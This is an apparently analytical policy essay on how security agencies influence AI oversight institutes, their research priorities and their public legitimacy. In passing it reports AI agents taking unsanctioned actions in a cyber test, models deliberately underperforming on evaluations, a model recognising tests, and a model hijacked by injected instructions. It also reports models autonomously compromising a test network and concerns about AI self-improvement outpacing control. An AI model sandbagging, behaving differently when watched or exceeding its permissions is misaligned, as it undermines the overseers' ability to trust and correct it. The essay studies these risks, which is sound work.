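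Zelikow and colleagues did not ask for the security agencies to take charge either. They praised the British and American institutes, both in civilian departments, and described the American one as a hub that could also do classified work with the agencies. They said evaluators should inform decisions about risks and benefits but leave the decisions to democratic government. Their support for a civilian hub is notable because one of them, Eric Schmidt, chaired the national security commission on AI, and another, Jason Matheny, came from the intelligence agencies.

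Officials may also doubt that outsiders can keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with codenames for the most sensitive projects. But METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and had probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A small non-profit is probably easier to break into than the NSA, which is a good reason to keep some material in government buildings. Still, intelligence agencies do not keep secrets perfectly either. The NSA lost a huge number of documents to Snowden, and a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing its hacking tools in 2016.

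The hardest part of the objection concerns goodwill, because an agency without it can obey a rule to share information and still leave out the remark that would have made the information useful. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted the nuclear safety board's access to its sites, staff and documents. Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal right of access. A legal right cannot create goodwill, but an overseer can enforce it when officials do not cooperate. UK AISI has no such right against GCHQ or the developers, and Executive Order 14409 gives CAISSI none against the NSA.

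## Priorities: which risks get examined and which drop out

An oversight body that is free to publish everything it finds can still miss a danger it never looked for. Agenda-setting means deciding which questions get attention, before anyone decides the answers. Testing a model's hacking skill uses staff, computing power and model access that could have gone to another test, so every body that tests frontier models has an agenda, whether or not a security agency helped to write it.

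### When does a risk become a security matter?

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, explains how an issue comes to count as a matter of security, a process it calls securitisation. A speaker with some standing, often a minister or a general, claims that something threatens the survival of a state or a way of life. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim and so tolerates measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy or the suspension of ordinary procedure.

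Whether a response counts as securitisation does not depend on whether the threat is real. A government facing a real flood can pay for barriers out of its normal budget, or declare an emergency and postpone an election. Only postponing the election would count.

By this definition, most AI testing is ordinary attention to a danger. UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers, and ministers set its budget in the usual way. When Peter Kyle renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, he spoke of people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", according to the UK government. This resembles the language Buzan and his colleagues describe, but Kyle asked for no unusual powers and said the institute's work "won't change".

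Some American decisions in 2026 come closer to meeting the definition. The June export order against Anthropic's models was fast and secretive, but it used ordinary export law, and Anthropic obeyed while disputing the reasons. The NSA's request for a pause in cryptography research fits better, because officials cited a foreign threat and companies reportedly stopped work that no law forbade. The public learned of the request only afterwards, so the companies were the only audience that could accept it. Scholars have long disagreed about who counts as the audience, and the request meets the definition only if the companies do.

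### What UK AISI added and removed

In 2023 ministers gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its mission is now to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page. Both missions could cover almost any risk, so the lists of subjects are a better guide to priorities. The table compares the early testing priorities in the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with the six areas in *Our Research Agenda*, which the institute first published in May 2025.

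| Risk | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Included | A separate area |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included under "dual-use science" |
| Crime | Cyber-crime | A separate area covering many crimes |
| Loss of control | Included | Included under "autonomous systems" |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Included under "human influence" |
| Wider effects on society | Included | Included under "societal resilience" |
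| Bias and discrimination | Included | Not among the six areas |
| Privacy harms | Included | Not among the six areas |

The UK government announced in February 2025 that its AI Security Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been a planned subject, but freedom of speech was not among the institute's 2023 testing priorities. Because the announcement partly excluded work the institute had not planned, it seems to have been meant more as a signal to outsiders than as an instruction to staff.

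Bias was also a low priority before the institute changed its name. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, written for the 2023 summit, focused on misuse and loss of control and left misinformation, bias and job losses to existing international forums. Kyle (2025) therefore had some justification for telling the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name "better reflects" what the institute did.

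The 2025 agenda also gives priority to risks that could cause "severe and widespread harm" or threaten national security. This makes bias less likely to be examined, because bias usually harms many people modestly. A model that slightly lowers the credit scores of a million applicants may do more total harm than a successful fraud, but it would not look like an emergency.

Crime gained the most attention. A new team at the institute works with the Home Office to study how AI might help people commit offences such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In one project, staff and other officials wrote requests for criminal advice, such as how to embezzle money without a company's auditors noticing. They reworded the requests to create a large set, gave them to several models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that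 the test used only text and single requests, so it could not show what help a persistent criminal might get.

The institute also gained a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, took this as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. In AI Now's statement on the new name, Khlaaf partly welcomed this, because such systems can leak sensitive data and open new routes for hackers. But Khlaaf warned that superficial checks might give the systems a "clean chit" before they were ready, and wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. No post title or summary on the institute's blog mentions the defence laboratory, so the public cannot yet tell whether the partnership has produced the scrutiny Khlaaf hoped for.

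Other critics were more hostile. One quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) argued that the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator and neglect systems that malfunction. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

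### Counting the institute's publications

The institute's later output tests that prediction. The table sorts 97 posts on the AISI blog by main subject, judged from their titles and summaries. Some posts could fit in two rows, such as the report on agents that took unsanctioned action during a cyber test, which appears under alignment and control.

| Main subject | February 2024 to renaming | Rest of 2025 | January to October 2026 |
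|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability and defence | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Alignment and control | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Persuasion and effects on society | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Methods, tools and institute news | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 25 | 31 | 41 |

Alignment and control account for a quarter of the posts since the renaming, more than any other specific risk. In separate studies, staff tried ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests, and looked for misaligned behaviour in three Anthropic models, one of them before release. So the Center for AI Policy was wrong about malfunction, at least for this institute.

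Cyber work did not increase immediately after the renaming, since all nine cyber posts published after it date from 2026. No title or summary from either period mentions bias, so the blog gives no evidence of a bias programme that the new remit could have ended.

However, blog posts are a poor measure of secret work. The institute left the details of its dual-use science research out of its agenda, saying it could not publish all its methods and objectives. Two posts on biology may represent the work of a large team. The count of posts can show that alignment research continued, but not how much staff time went to private work for security partners.

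### CAISI and Chinese models

The American centre's remit changed more clearly. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced CAISI in June 2025, he wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also investigate "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems. President Biden's 2024 memorandum had also covered systems that act on their own and, where appropriate, discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, none of which Lutnick named.

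Observers disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the view that the institute's "core mission" would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

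The centre's publications support Carvao on one point. Before the change, it published tests of two models, both American: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, it has published tests of at least five Chinese models or groups of models: DeepSeek's, Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

The centre's DeepSeek evaluation compared the company's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from a user's task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). This is a security problem for any business that lets such a model read its email. The centre also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average for the same results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings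 and Risks* lists cost and adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. Comparisons of cost and adoption are useful to a customer or an export promoter, but they are of little use for assessing danger.

The centre also counted how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims. On a set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as the American models. NIST published a "CCP alignment score" for Kimi K2 Thinking alongside its results for hacking, programming, science and mathematics.

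Political slant in a model's answers would normally be a question of bias or free speech, which Lutnick omitted and Kyle ruled out. Here it counts as a security risk because the developer is Chinese. The slant may well be worse in Chinese models, since Chinese law requires developers to censor them. But the centre appears to have published no comparable work on whether any model, foreign or American, discriminates against its users.

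### Khlaaf and Myers West on risk thresholds

Both institutes mainly ask what a model can do. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that this is the wrong question for AI that armed forces will use. They would instead ask how often a system may fail, and how much harm it may do, before it is too dangerous for a particular job.

The paper defines risk tolerance as the amount of harm a society will put up with, and a risk threshold as the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Its main example comes from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life, and a design target far below that.

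Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. One adds up the total, so 365 people each disabled for a day count the same as one person disabled for a year. The other treats the single year-long disability as worse. He thought autocracies and armies tend to use the total, while democracies mix the two.

Engineers turn a threshold into a requirement they can check. Industry uses four "safety integrity levels" for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. The lowest level allows 1 to 10 failures per 100 times the system is needed, and the highest allows 1 to 10 per 100,000. The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets its requirement in a specified setting. The Pentagon's own standard, MIL-STD-882, defines acceptable risk for military equipment.

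Khlaaf and Myers West argue from four premises:

1. In a democracy, the public and its representatives decide how much risk to accept, and technical experts only measure it.
2. Nobody has agreed such thresholds for AI.
3. AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with looser standards of their own, which they justify by an arms race with China and by the possibility that AI could destroy humanity.
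4. Those standards rely on general tests of capability, which cannot show that a system is safe for a particular military task.

One paper concludes that armed forces will accept AI that fails more often than they allow their other equipment to, and that civilian standards could fall as a result. It calls this "safety revisionism" because companies keep terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but change what they mean. In one of its examples, the Israeli military used an algorithm to estimate from mobile phone data how many civilians were in an area of Gaza. The algorithm took no account of phones that were switched off or of children who had none, and a high score on a general benchmark would not have revealed these omissions.

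The claim about democratic decisions works better as an ideal than as an account of what happened. In a well-known 1969 article, Starr, who had run a company that built reactors, worked out acceptable risk from the dangers people already tolerated, such as driving, rather than by asking them. American regulators adopted numerical safety goals for reactors only in 1986, after years of public consultation. This history shows that nuclear engineers did not wait for permission either, though it does not defeat the argument that the public should decide.

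Agreed thresholds are mostly lacking. Executive Order 14409 created one, but it is secret, covers only cyber capability, and is based on what a model can do rather than how much harm is acceptable. Military buyers do have some rules. *Off Target* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, reports that under the defence act for 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and the intelligence agencies to set tests for models before buying them.

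CNAS also quotes the best evidence that talk of a race lowers standards. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Khlaaf and Myers West had described this trade-off the year before.

The evidence that fear of existential risk lowers standards is much weaker. Anthropic's leaders often warn of catastrophe, yet the company kept its ban on autonomous warfare when the Pentagon wanted it lifted. Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that Anthropic had already put Claude into military systems, and that its chief executive had co-written an article about keeping America's lead in AI. That would show that people who fear catastrophe can also be enthusiastic about a race, but not that the fear lowers standards.

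The critics' strongest point is that capability tests don't show whether a model is safe for a particular use. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft against requirements for its type and use, not as a "generic vehicle". Similarly, a model that easily breaks into a computer network may still mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. But UK AISI, which they criticise for relying on capability evaluations, does not claim to certify systems as safe. Its agenda also describes using fault tree analysis, a method from nuclear and aviation engineering that starts with a failure and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

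Capability tests also address the separate question of what an attacker could do with a model. Setting an acceptable failure rate does not reduce this risk, because a model that reliably breaks into hospital computer systems is doing what the attacker wants.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West do not compare the failure rates of military AI and other equipment, and the effect they describe on civilian standards is a prediction. They point to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that chose capability evaluations and was replaced by a unit for "rapid" experimentation, but they found few details of how that unit would test systems.

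### Misalignment as a defence problem

CNAS shares Khlaaf and Myers West's worry about unreliable military AI but disagrees about the remedy. Khlaaf and Myers West regard alignment as a distraction from established safety engineering. CNAS argues that established methods work well for ordinary software, where engineers can trace the rules, but much less well for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training. In 1991 a timing error in ordinary software stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, but engineers could find and correct that kind of fault in the code.

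A misaligned system has learned the wrong objective, so making it more capable can make it more dangerous. In one experiment that CNAS describes, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a course. When they moved the coin, the program kept going right. It had learned to go right instead of to reach the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training. A targeting system with the same kind of fault might pass every trial and then attack the wrong targets in a war.

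Trials are also less informative if a model can recognise them. In some alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. This is also a problem for traditional engineers, whose field trials assume that equipment behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking it. CNAS therefore wants agencies to run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators, and to see whether their controls would stop it.

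A CNAS paper in March 2026 also asked for CAISI to include alignment among its focus areas, which suggests that CNAS saw a gap there. The American remit had narrowed in a way that the British one had not. But the paper is only modest evidence that security institutions themselves care about alignment, because Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded it. The October guidance on "control incidents" from the NSA, CAISSI and other agencies is better evidence, because the NSA put its own name to it.

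By November 2026, concern about loss of control had reached Britain's prime minister. The institute had been closer to him since July, when he broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned him in a letter that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to extracts in The Straits Times. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

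The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called this a dangerous tipping point and proposed a G-20 agreement with independent checks on AI development. His language was more alarming than Kyle's had been in Munich, but he called for diplomacy, and the danger he described did not depend on a foreign enemy.

### The growth in cyber capability

Cyber-attacks have also become a more serious risk. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes how two OpenAI models performed on its hardest simulated company network. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed to take over the network.

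The conditions favoured the attacker. Staff had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. Still, no model had beaten the institute's small and weakly defended test network until April, so the change in eight months was very large.

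Open models, which are less secure, are also catching up with closed ones at cyber tasks. In July the institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Developers can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards, but they cannot recall an open one. Even an institute with no connection to GCHQ would have had good reason to spend more on cyber testing in 2026.

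### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

Some subjects drop out because a law excludes them from an overseer's authority. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence services.

The EU AI Act's exemption for military and national security systems grew during the negotiations. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. In December 2022 the national governments in the Council of the EU agreed a version that added defence and national security. France was among the strongest supporters of a broad exemption. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 had no general exemption for national security, but its negotiators accepted one in the final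 talks that December.

Governments had a legal argument, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. They could also point out that international law already governs the conduct of war. Civil liberties groups replied that the treaties did not require such a wide exclusion. In 2020 the EU's highest court had ruled that governments that made telephone companies keep customers' data could not avoid EU privacy law simply by citing national security.

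A police force that uses facial recognition software to look for a suspect has to follow the Act's rules. But if an intelligence service uses a facial recognition tool made only for national security, the Act places no obligations on the service or the supplier, even if the tool often misidentifies people from one ethnic group. The Act still covers a product made for both police and intelligence work. It also covers a general model sold to the public, even if an army buys it, but probably not a version built only for the armed forces.

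As a result, the Act gives no civilian body in the EU the power to check how often a military targeting system picks the wrong person. Defence ministries run their own tests, and international law requires many states to review whether new weapons are lawful, but governments seldom publish the results. National parliaments would have to make the public decision on acceptable risk that Khlaaf and Myers West want. The negotiating history clearly shows that governments wanted the exclusion, but not how far their intelligence agencies had asked for it.

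### Security influence, party politics or better models?

If security agencies changed the institutes' priorities, work on the agencies' concerns should have grown soon after the institutes formed ties with them, even where the risk was stable. If party politics drove the changes, they should have followed elections and affected subjects that politicians argue about in public. If improvements in the models were the cause, work on a danger should have increased as models became more capable of producing it, including at organizations without ties to the agencies.

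Party politics is the best explanation for the exclusion of bias and free speech. Intelligence agencies had no obvious reason to want bias research stopped, since a biased model can mislead an analyst as easily as anyone else. But American conservatives had complained for years that such work led to censorship. On 11 February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Three days later Kyle renamed the British institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he also rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised growth.

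Khlaaf and Myers West cite a Politico article from that week headlined "Britain dances to JD Vance's tune". The timing fits that account, but a new name and a defence partnership usually take more than three days to arrange, so ministers may have planned the change earlier with the new American administration in mind.

Lutnick's motives are easier to identify. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", and CIO Dive reported his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This suggests he was probably not acting for the security agencies when he launched the centre, even though he then gave it mostly security work.

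More capable AI models explain the increase in the British institute's cyber publications better than politics or security ties do. The increase came a year after the institute was renamed and coincided with the arrival of models that could carry out multi-step attacks. OpenAI also rated its two Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk on its own scale, and it is unlikely to have done so to please GCHQ.

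Security agencies have most plausibly influenced UK AISI's choice of partners and its rule for selecting risks. The institute's agenda lists the National Cyber Security Centre, the defence laboratory and the wider "national security community" as partners, and allows its list of risks to change after advice from "governments, society and national security". This gives the agencies a regular way to suggest subjects. But ministers may have wanted this as much as the agencies did, since Kyle also pressed the Alan Turing Institute to make defence and security the core of its work. If the agencies did redirect UK AISI's research, the evidence would most likely be in its work on dual-use science, about which it publishes very little.

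## Perceived legitimacy: who trusts a security-linked overseer

An overseer can study the right risks and do the work well, yet few people may believe its results. Their belief depends partly on the overseer's legitimacy. A body is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to decide and decides properly. It has perceived legitimacy if the people affected believe this about it. People can support a brutal police force or hate a fair regulator, so surveys of trust cannot establish whether a body deserves that trust.

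Political scientists who study the European Union have described three sources of legitimacy. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished between input legitimacy, which comes from having a say in decisions, and output legitimacy, which comes from good results. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from fair, open and competent procedure. She argued that good procedure cannot make up for bad results, but that biased or corrupt procedure can make people doubt even good results.

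Ties to security agencies should help an overseer's legitimacy most through better results, because the agencies' expertise probably improves testing. They tend to make its procedures harder to trust, since outsiders cannot inspect a classified test. They also leave the public with less of a say. Voters choose the government that runs the agencies, but they cannot object to a threshold they have never seen. Secrecy also reduces the credit an overseer gets for good results. If the NSA privately persuaded a company to fix a dangerous model, the public might never hear about it.

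### The public and AI researchers disagreed about the military

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Each person rated their confidence in five organisations, picked at random from a list of 15, "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". Of those asked about the US military, 49% had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in it, almost the same as for university researchers (50%) and more than for technology companies (44%). Intelligence agencies did slightly worse than the military.

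The military and the NSA appeared only on this list of possible developers. On a separate question about who should manage AI, 41% had confidence in technology companies and 26% in the federal government. The survey therefore shows that many Americans would have let the armed forces build AI, but not whether they wanted them to oversee AI built by others.

AI researchers trusted the US military much less than the public did. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey, conducted in autumn 2019, asked how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public's interest if those organisations could "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI". On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), researchers working in the United States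 gave the US military an average of 0.73, compared with the public's 1.56 in the 2018 survey. Researchers gave scientific associations more than 2, and the European Union 1.98.

The two surveys used different wording, and only 17% of the researchers invited took part, so the exact size of the gap means little. But *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a survey for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found something similar. Only 160 of the roughly 4,000 AI professionals contacted at American companies in spring 2020 replied. Of the 75 who answered a question about trust, a minority trusted the US military to develop AI in the public interest, while more than three quarters trusted universities and their own employer.

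Despite their distrust, about 38% of these people felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. Those who had already done such work were more positive. Doing the work may have built trust, or people who disliked the Pentagon may have avoided its projects.

Aiken and colleagues also asked about individual agencies. Most of those who rated NIST viewed it favourably, while ratings of the NSA leaned slightly unfavourable. Only 67 people answered this part, and about half of them rated NIST. Still, the ratings suggest that this group would initially have viewed a testing centre more favourably inside NIST than inside the NSA.

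All of these answers predate the first government testing institutes and the large Pentagon contracts with AI companies. The researchers who objected most strongly may have left those companies since, and others may have got used to the work.

### Who should oversee AI? Polls from 2025 and 2026

Most Americans think oversight of AI is important, but they don't agree on who should provide it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 adults from March and April 2025. In it, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any single arrangement. Of those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between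 government and business.

RAND's list included the US government but no security agency. The more people worried about China leading the world in AI, the more likely they were to choose the US government or private firms over "none of the above". Worry about China had no clear link with choosing a multinational partnership. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if fear of a rival makes people more willing to leave AI to national institutions.

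In a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, 14% chose the military as the body they trusted with decisions about AI, and another 14% chose AI companies. An independent scientific or ethics review board was chosen more than any other body, but by only 22%, and 25% did not know whom to trust. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, commissioned the poll and reported the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

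General opinion of the security agencies was divided that month. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a poll of 1,063 citizens, found that 35% trusted the Defense Department and 33% distrusted it. Trust and distrust of the NSA were equal at 29%, while distrust of the CIA exceeded trust by about ten points. These trust levels are lower than the military's 49% in 2018, but YouGov asked about the agencies in general, not about AI, so the comparison is poor evidence of a decline.

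Trust in government oversight also depends on party. In March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to The Next Web (2026). If Democrats' trust rises under a Democratic president, an overseer close to the White House would lose one group of supporters and gain another whenever the presidency changed parties.

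Technology companies have lost popularity too. In June 2026, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that 52% of voters saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% chose Big Tech and 58% chose big government. A government overseer may therefore gain support simply because people like the companies less.

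### Polls on the Anthropic dispute

Two polls asked about the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on military use. ITIF's poll came two days before the deadline. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. A third poll, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, a week after the government made Anthropic suspend two models.

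| Poll | Question | Company | Government or military | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, or must they give the military full access? | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| Change Research, March | Do you side with Anthropic or with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth? | 47% | 31% | 21% |
| Change Research, March | Should a company decide how its AI is used, or may the military use any important American technology? | 42% | 17% | 41%, including 23% for a compromise |
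| Verasight, June | Who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety? | 16% | 49% | 35% |
| Verasight, June | Do you trust Anthropic or the US government more to judge whether the model is safe? | 14% | 30% | 56% |

People backed Anthropic in winter and the government in summer, probably without changing their minds. The earlier questions were about a military customer that wanted fewer limits, and the later ones were about a government that might impose more. Someone who wants strict limits on AI could consistently have sided with Anthropic in March and with the government in June. In the June survey, 80% supported giving the federal government the power to block a risky system.

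The wording of the question may also have affected the results. Change Research told voters that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth thought companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. A question that stressed the danger to soldiers might have won more support for his position. Many people also knew little about the dispute. In ITIF's poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about it.

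Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Voters from military families favored Anthropic by 44% to 35%, which was closer to the average than to either party. Views of the Pentagon's position therefore seem more closely tied to party than to personal links to the armed forces.

An overseer close to the NSA has a further difficulty, because people associate the agency with surveillance. In a March 2026 Morning Consult poll of 2,200 Americans, published by the campaign group ARI (2026), 62% said the government should not be allowed to use AI to track citizens' communications and movements continuously, while 24% said it should. People who oppose such tracking might distrust an NSA test of an AI model's hacking skills, even though the test involves no surveillance.

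None of these polls measures how much trust an overseer loses through a security tie, because none changed the overseer's identity while keeping the rest of the question the same. Aiken and colleagues ran an experiment that varied the purpose of a Pentagon project but kept the sponsor constant. Willingness to work on it was 86% for humanitarian relief in the United States and 42% for an American battlefield project, in groups of about 20 people. To measure the effect of a security tie, researchers could show everyone the same test report, tell a random half that the NSA wrote it and the others that NIST did, and compare how many in each group believed it. They would need to repeat this in Britain, since American polls are a poor guide to what the British think of GCHQ and UK AISI.

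### The curve numbers that nobody could explain

Cryptography offers a long-running example of a security agency contributing to a public standard without explaining itself. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which browsers now use to check that many websites are genuine. The NSA had supplied a number called a seed for each curve "with no explanation or justification", as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) puts it.

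The seeds were meant to show that nobody had hand-picked the curves. Each curve's equation contains a constant, *b*. The designers put the curve's seed through a hash function, which produces random-looking output and which nobody knows how to reverse, and calculated *b* from the result. Anyone could repeat these steps to confirm that *b* came from the seed, but they couldn't tell where the seed came from.

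This left a loophole. Suppose one curve in a billion billion had a weakness known only to the NSA. With enough computing power, the agency could try one seed after another until it hit a weak curve, even though it could not work backwards from a weak curve to a seed. It could then publish that seed, which would look as random as any other.

For years the best explanation was that Jerry Solinas, who worked at the NSA, had made the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". According to an account in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023), Solinas later tried to reconstruct the seeds to reassure people, but had forgotten the sentence. He died in early 2023. That autumn Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a $12,288 bounty for the sentence, tripled if the winner gave it to charity.

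Most specialists were not very worried about the NIST curves. In 2015 the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness in them that had escaped everyone else for more than 15 years. But suspicion was not foolish. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points to the back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA's random number generator. NIST approved that generator six years after publishing the curves, so a later scandal damaged trust in earlier, unrelated work.

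In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, using its model Claude, found that there had been no joke. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The program tried one 20-byte number after another, and the 1,842nd became the seed. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and got the same numbers.

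The discovery leaves very little room for a deliberate weakness. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described how the NSA might have exploited 2⁷⁰ possible choices of seed, about a thousand billion billion. The years 1997 and 1998 contain only about 63 million seconds, so even if the NSA had picked the most convenient second, and any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed, it would have had only about a billion choices. If one curve in a billion billion were weak, a billion attempts would have had about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a weak one. The NSA could have found a much more common weakness, but other researchers would probably have found it by now. Nobody knows why about half of the suitable seeds never appeared in the standard.

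The harm done by the years of doubt is hard to measure. Valsorda writes that speculation "harmed confidence in robust cryptographic systems", and Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that this kind of doubt "chips away at trust". Neither gives a figure, and Anthropic points out that most researchers already trusted the curves. Engineers kept using them throughout. The clearest harm is that a reassuring answer arrived 26 years late, when quantum-resistant signatures were about to replace the curves.

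The NSA seems to have given no explanation of its method at the time and then lost track of what it had done. By the time Solinas wanted to reassure people, he no longer could. There is no sign that the agency was hiding the method to protect a secret, and a sentence or two about it in the original standard would have prevented most of the argument.

The NSA's classified test for frontier models could create the same problem. If the agency is wrongly accused in 2040 of having favoured a company, it will need records that outsiders believe nobody has altered. It could publish a hash of the test now, which would reveal none of the questions but would later prove that they had not changed. The hash would not show that the test was good. Clearing the agency would also be harder than it was with the seeds, because outsiders can rerun a random number generator but not the director's judgment about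 where to set a threshold.

### Allies and China

Foreign governments have to decide whether to rely on American and British test results they did not help produce. In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to compare methods and run joint tests. The network later dropped "safety" from its name, as its American and British members had done.

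Security ties probably affect trust unevenly within this network. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia have shared signals intelligence for decades, so the NSA's involvement could reassure their governments and make classified results easier to pass on. Kenya and Singapore are outside that arrangement and may receive only a summary. Some European governments also remember the Snowden documents, which showed that the NSA had spied on allied leaders.

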